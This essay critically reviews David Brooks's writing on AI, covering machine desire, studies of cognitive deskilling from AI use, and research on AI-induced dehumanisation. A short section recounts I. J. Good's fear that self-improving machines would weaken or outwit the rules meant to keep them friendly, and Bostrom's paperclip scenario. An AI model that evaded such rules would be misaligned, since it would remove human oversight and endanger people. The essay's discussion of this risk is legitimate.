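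The philosopher Dorothea Olkowski offers some biological support for that case in *The brain is not a computer*. Drawing on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, Olkowski argues that consciousness originates in the brainstem, the most ancient part of the brain, and not in the cortex, which handles reasoning and language, and that body chemistry and emotion shape it throughout. If this is right, a program trained on text has learned what people say but has none of the appetite underneath. That would be a good reason to doubt that language models feel hunger or anything else.

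Olkowski also argues that the brain's signalling is too chemical, too slow and too entangled with the body to reduce to the yes-or-no logic of computers. This is less convincing, since computers routinely simulate slow chemical processes. A better argument would be that a system simulating hunger need not feel hungry, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. In any case, the theory is about consciousness, and a system could pursue goals without being conscious.

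Looking inside a machine won't settle whether it wants anything. In *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), Erik J. Larson recalls that the philosopher Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk around in it as in a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing against one another but nothing to explain a perception. Brooks reasons in much the same way when he looks at a language model and sees prediction but no desire, though a visitor to an enlarged brain would also see only cells and chemicals.

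Hofstadter's remarks to Kim also count against Brooks's claim that AI has no self. Hofstadter said that when the automated voice at the drugstore speaks as if it were somebody, he has no sense that anyone is there, but that GPT-4 felt as though something more was present that merited the word "I". He worried that real selves were already appearing. This was only an impression, and a program trained on human writing will naturally write as if it had a self. Still, Brooks had known of the interview since 2023, and he did not answer Hofstadter when, in 2026, he fell back on the claim that AI has no self.

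### Danger without desire

Even if machines lack desires, as Brooks argues, they can still hurt people, because harm doesn't require a motive. In 2018 and 2019, flight-control software acting on faulty sensor readings repeatedly pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 Max airliners until they crashed, killing 346 people.

The mathematician I. J. Good, an early theorist of machines that design better machines, came to fear them late in life. According to the New Statesman (2023), Good thought that as the machines improved themselves, they would weaken or outwit the rules meant to keep them friendly. He did not expect them to be hostile, but he thought that if they then destroyed people inadvertently, they would not care. Brooks says that AI has no "structure of cares" and offers this as a reason to value human beings, but Good feared the machines because of this same lack.

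Larson distrusts arguments of this kind. The best known is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that sets out to make paperclips and ends up using up everything else, including people. According to Engelsberg Ideas, we learn less about AI from such thought experiments than about our own intuitions and fears. That is a fair warning about probability, since a story cannot show how likely it is to come true. But this one does show that a machine can be dangerous without malice or any other feeling.

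Brooks announces that much smarter entities are on the way, then goes straight on to what this means for the definition of humanity. He never asks who will control them or what goals they will have. In July 2024 the only danger he saw was misuse by bad people, as Ahlqvist complained. He came nearest to these questions in November 2023, when he tied the safety of the world to the culture of one company.

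Brooks had already heard the warning that AI could destroy humanity. In the podcast, Hofstadter said it was unclear whether AI systems would do so, but "certainly conceivable", and that even if they didn't, they would make humanity a very small phenomenon beside something far more intelligent. Brooks left out the possibility of destruction and quoted the answer from the small phenomenon onwards. In the same New Yorker essay that Brooks used to defend the limitationist view, Lanier wrote that bad design of the new tools could lead to human extinction, and he told UnHerd that people could use the technology to destroy themselves. Brooks adopted Lanier's description of AI but left out the warning about extinction. In the June essay, Brooks worries about a slower harm, in which willing users let AI do their thinking until they can no longer do it well themselves.

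## What AI does to its users, and the charge of overreaction

This worry doesn't depend on how clever AI becomes. A child who always uses a calculator may never learn to multiply, even though the calculator will never surpass a mathematician. So Brooks didn't contradict himself when he warned readers about AI in early July 2025 and told Cowen less than three weeks later that he was unthreatened by it. In the same interview, on Conversations with Tyler, he called AI "kryptonite" for a student who has it write every paper. Others shared this worry. In October 2025 the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah wrote in an Atlantic essay, *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, that public anxiety had shifted "from apocalypse to atrophy".

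### The essay-writing experiment

In the July column, Brooks criticized AI for offering "excellence without effort". His main evidence was an MIT Media Lab study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), in which 54 people wrote essays in three equal groups, one using ChatGPT, one using a search engine and one using no tools. Each group kept the same method for three sessions. In a fourth session, 18 participants returned, and those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided while those who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

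The researchers recorded the writers' brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and estimated how strongly the signal at each electrode influenced the signals at the others, which they called connectivity. Compared with the unaided writers, connectivity was 34% to 48% lower in the search engine group and up to 55% lower in the ChatGPT group. About 83% of the ChatGPT users had difficulty quoting from their own essays, and fewer of them felt the work was fully theirs. In the fourth session, former ChatGPT users still showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands. This is the only brain result that suggests an effect lasting beyond the use of the tool, and it comes from fewer than 18 people.

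Brooks told his readers that the study's sample was "really small", that nobody had peer reviewed the work yet, and that they should "put in all your caveats". He cited the study anyway because what it suggested seemed intuitively true to him. That is honest, but it also means he would probably have written much the same column without it.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that a study designed like Kosmyna's needs about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also found that Kosmyna's team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without explaining how they chose them, and was vague about how it corrected for the false positives that so many tests produce. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT users seemed to show more engagement than the unaided writers. Weaker connectivity might also reflect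 a different strategy or less motivation.

Their most damaging point for Brooks concerns how well people could quote their own writing. He wrote that search engine users did this better than ChatGPT users, and that people who used only their brains were "a lot better". Stanković and colleagues report no detectable difference between the search engine users and the unaided writers. Brooks drew the moral "more effort, more reward", but here the search engine users saved some effort with no detectable loss. The ChatGPT users' failure is also less alarming than it sounds, because people who paste in a sentence never wrote it and can hardly be expected to recite it.

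When Brooks returned to the experiment in his June 2026 essay, he left out the caveats. He also described the 55% as a decline in people's connectivity when they use ChatGPT, although it was a difference between two separate groups.

### Passengers, optimizers and marathoners

The June essay sorts people by their need for cognition, the psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys hard thinking. Brooks calls those who enjoy it least Productive Passengers. He predicts that AI will make their tasks easy, so they will get more done but their minds will weaken. Reluctant Optimizers, in the middle, will see the danger and resolve to avoid it, but will be too busy to follow through. Mental Marathoners, who like the effort, will keep thinking for themselves, much as people still run 26.2 miles although they could drive, and will use AI to think more.

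Brooks expects the marathoners to become ever more productive and happy while everyone else falls into "a kind of mental underclass". He adds that this is not inevitable, because people's willingness to make an effort depends partly on their surroundings. Schools and employers could strengthen it by giving people more control over their work, a sense of growing skill and colleagues who care about them.

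The types are easy to recognise, but Brooks has little evidence that AI will affect them as he describes. He cites a pre-chatbot review of more than 100 studies of people with a high need for cognition, but no study that sorts AI users by this trait and follows them over time. His comparison with marathons doesn't support the forecast either. Running keeps people fit, but businesses still use vans to deliver goods. If machines will soon be much smarter than people, as Brooks says in the same essay, the marathoners may stay sharp and enjoy themselves without being much more productive than the passengers.

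### Which harms last

Brooks's most striking statistic is about colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find growths that might turn into cancer. AI can help by pointing out these growths. Brooks reports that doctors found them in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they used AI, and in only 22.4% after they had used it and then "had it taken away".

The figures are right, but nobody had withdrawn the AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. AI was part of routine practice in the later period, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. The comparison covered 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors, according to The Decoder. Each doctor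 had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the drop appeared at several centres and among most of the doctors. Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News that this pointed to "a genuine change in behavior".

That is serious evidence, because it comes from experts treating real patients. But the patients before and after were different people, and an observational comparison can't rule out that the later ones had fewer growths. The doctors might also have looked less carefully when no machine was helping, which practice or a warning might correct. Brooks's conclusion that their skills "had seriously declined" goes a little further than the evidence.

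The doctors also don't fit well into his three types. They trained for years and examined thousands of patients, so presumably they are not all mental misers. If most of them got worse, the harm probably depends more on how people use AI than on what kind of people they are. The worry then applies to more people, and society is less likely to divide into two species.

Brooks also cites an experiment on about ten minutes of AI help, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants 15 problems with fractions. A randomly chosen group could use GPT-5 on the first 12 problems, and could get the right answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, people who had lost the AI solved 57% and skipped 20%,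 while those who never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in the comparison. They had excluded people who couldn't do basic fractions, but weak participants with AI could get past this filter by copying its answers. They ran the experiment again with 585 people after exclusions, this time testing everyone beforehand. The solve rates were closer, at 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

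In the repeat, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as those without AI. Brooks therefore advises asking for hints rather than answers. This is probably good advice, but the participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to begin with. He also writes of "severe declines in motivation and ability" among people who ask for answers. That group's solve rate fell by 11 percentage points from the initial test.

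The session lasted about a quarter of an hour, and the final problems came straight after the others. So the experiment shows that AI help can make people do worse and give up sooner a few minutes later. It can't show that the effect would last until the next day, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether such effects build up. They also describe the MIT experiment as small and two other studies as correlational: the colonoscopy research and a survey by Michael Gerlich that links AI use with weaker critical thinking. Brooks cites all four studies within a few paragraphs as if they carried equal weight.

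His example of what he calls "cognitive surrender" concerns a different problem, which is trusting AI too much while using it. He writes that researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School had an AI give occasional wrong answers, and that people accepted them 80% of the time. To show that AI had made people more gullible, the researchers would have to compare the same people, or similar ones, before and after a long period of use.

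Schools provide better evidence of lasting harm. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their own AI use, describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could do for them and did worse on such material in later supervised tests. Liu and colleagues mention a randomised trial in which high school students who had practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to guide the students partly prevented this.

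Students who skip the practice don't learn the skill, which explains these results without a theory of the brain. The results support the July column better than the EEG recordings do, because Brooks was writing mainly about students. They are weaker evidence that adults lose abilities they already have. The main evidence for that is still the colonoscopy findings.

### Machines that seem to feel

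Brooks's essay *AI Is Already Making Us Less Human*, published in The Atlantic in about September 2026, discusses how AI may harm people's regard for one another. It draws on experiments by Hye-young Kim of the London School of Economics (LSE) and Ann McGill of the University of Chicago. *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) argues that people who see more humanity in machines come to see less of it in people. Dehumanisation here means crediting others with a little less thought or feeling than a full human being has, which is milder than hatred.

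The explanation for this claim starts from a well-known effect in psychology, in which thinking about one example shifts a person's judgement of the whole category. People who have just thought about a politician caught in a scandal, for example, trust politicians in general less. If a machine seems to have emotions, people loosely include it among the things that have humanlike minds. But they still think it has much less of a mind than a person does, so their estimate of humanlike minds in general falls. Kim and McGill call this assimilation.

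An extreme example has the opposite effect, because people compare things to it. After thinking about Michael Jordan, they rate themselves as less athletic. A machine with obviously inhuman powers should therefore make people seem more human.

Kim and McGill tested this in five main experiments. The second has two rows here because it had two versions of the robot.

| Participants | AI that seemed emotional | AI it was compared with | Result (emotional AI first) |
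|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | Robot dancing | Same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh working conditions, 1 to 7: 3.04 against 2.64 |
| 451, ordinary robot | Robot dancing | Same robot doing parkour | Dehumanisation of people in general, 1 to 7: 3.32 against 2.99 |
| 451, robot with X-ray and infrared vision | Robot dancing | Same robot doing parkour | Same scale: 2.83 against 3.16 |
| 651 | Virtual therapist | Medical diagnosis program; survey analyser | Same scale: 3.12 against 2.92 and 2.86 |
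| 280 | Article saying AI can empathise | Article saying AI can't really feel | Chose an Amazon gift card after reading about its warehouses: 65% against 52% |
| 331 | Customer service assistant that adapts to moods | Assistant that summarises the customer's details | Gave a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for human staff: 37% against 50% |

The harsh conditions in the first experiment included feeding factory workers meal-replacement shakes and housing them in tiny capsule rooms. In the last two experiments, participants also rated people and AI on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully mature human). Those who had read about an empathetic AI rated an average person at about 78, compared with 83 for the others.

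The effects were modest, with most differences on the rating scales between a fifth and two-fifths of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. But the results were in the same direction across several kinds of AI, and two of the experiments involved choices with small real consequences. The reversal for the robot with X-ray vision is the best evidence for the theory, because if participants had merely felt outclassed by machines, they should have thought less of people after seeing the more powerful robot.

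The participants watched a short video or read a description and answered questions straight afterwards. None had a conversation with an AI during the studies, so the results are not yet evidence about people who talk to a chatbot every day. Kim and McGill write that brief exposure changed attitudes "at least transiently". To show that AI is *already* making people less human, the claim in Brooks's title, researchers would have to find that regular users have lower regard for others and that their AI use came first.

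Most of the experiments also lacked a neutral group. In the gift card experiment, everyone read an article saying either that AI can empathise or that it can't really feel. The second article may have raised regard for people as much as the first lowered it. If so, Brooks's reassuring 2024 column, which listed at length the feelings that AI lacks, may have done its readers some good, whatever its faults as a forecast. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) similarly recommends that companies stress how AI differs from people and remind customers when they are dealing with a real person.

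In the experiments, this harm was also distinct from the fear of being surpassed. A sympathetic virtual therapist lowered people's regard for others, but a brilliant diagnosis program with no apparent feelings did not. The worry here is therefore about machines that seem to care, and many do. In the 2026 persuasion research, participants rated AI as more empathetic than professional fundraisers.

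### Is Brooks overreacting?

In *Need for cognition*, the blogger Doug Belshaw calls Brooks's worry about a mental underclass "overblown" and the three types "a little twee", though he thinks Brooks is "onto something" about the need for cognition. Belshaw doesn't explain why he finds the worry overblown. Brooks partly answers the charge by saying that the future he describes can be avoided, but this doesn't supply the missing evidence for his forecast.

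Belshaw also finds it interesting that Brooks never discusses neurodiversity, the differences in how people's brains work that include autism, dyslexia and attention deficit disorder. This is the better objection, and Brooks doesn't answer it in the June essay. He treats avoiding effort as a sign that someone doesn't enjoy thinking. But a dyslexic student may love difficult ideas and find typing them out miserable. If she dictates her argument to a chatbot and has it fix the spelling, she avoids a lot of effort while still doing all of the thinking.

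Cowen asked Brooks on stage whether AI ruins students any more than old-style cheating, which was common and bad for people but "didn't ruin generations". Brooks replied that the old kind took a lot of creativity, whereas this is "totalistic cheating", in which the model does most of the work. That isn't quite right, since a student who bought an essay or copied a friend's did none of the work either. Brooks would have had a stronger argument if he had said that AI makes cheating cheaper and easier. A bought essay cost money and a copied one required a willing friend, so most students wrote most of their own papers, but a chatbot will write all of them for little or nothing.

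In his July column, Brooks wrote that when he asked a roomful of college students how many used AI, almost every hand went up. He also retold a New Yorker story about a student who first claimed to use AI only for organising notes, then admitted to using it for any kind of writing. A show of hands can't distinguish cheating from looking something up, but the fall in study time on the tutoring program suggests a large change in how students study.

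Another objection is that people have always handed mental work to tools. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is AI Making Us Lazy?*, quotes a technology executive's response to the MIT experiment: "The spreadsheet didn't kill math; it built billion-dollar industries." The executive asked why anyone should want the brain to keep using the same resources for the same task. He was not replying to Brooks, but the objection applies to Brooks too, and it is a fair response to the EEG results, because a good tool is meant to reduce effort during a task.

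Newport agrees with the executive about business emails and reports, where the writing only serves to pass on information. He disagrees about education, where strain is often part of getting smarter, and compares using AI there to riding an electric scooter on boot camp marches. Brooks takes nearly the same position. He is happy for AI to write functional emails, but not essays or memos. Excluding memos is harder to defend if a memo's only purpose is to tell colleagues something.

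Newport's interviews with students complicate the July column too. He found that they talked to ChatGPT about their papers, often at such length that it saved no time, but that doing so let them avoid the worst moments of concentration. This may still do them some harm, but it differs from the cutting and pasting Brooks describes.

No prominent technologist seems to have answered either of Brooks's 2026 essays by name. The executive's argument could be extended into a stronger reply than any of Brooks's critics has made. Perhaps it doesn't matter if doctors find fewer growths without AI, as long as they always have AI, just as few people mind that they can no longer do long division.

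Calculators are almost never wrong, so their users lose little by forgetting how to check them. But hospitals, courts and employers still rely on people to notice when AI is wrong. If people accept four out of five of a chatbot's errors, as Brooks reports, citing Wharton research, they already check poorly, and losing the skill themselves is unlikely to help.
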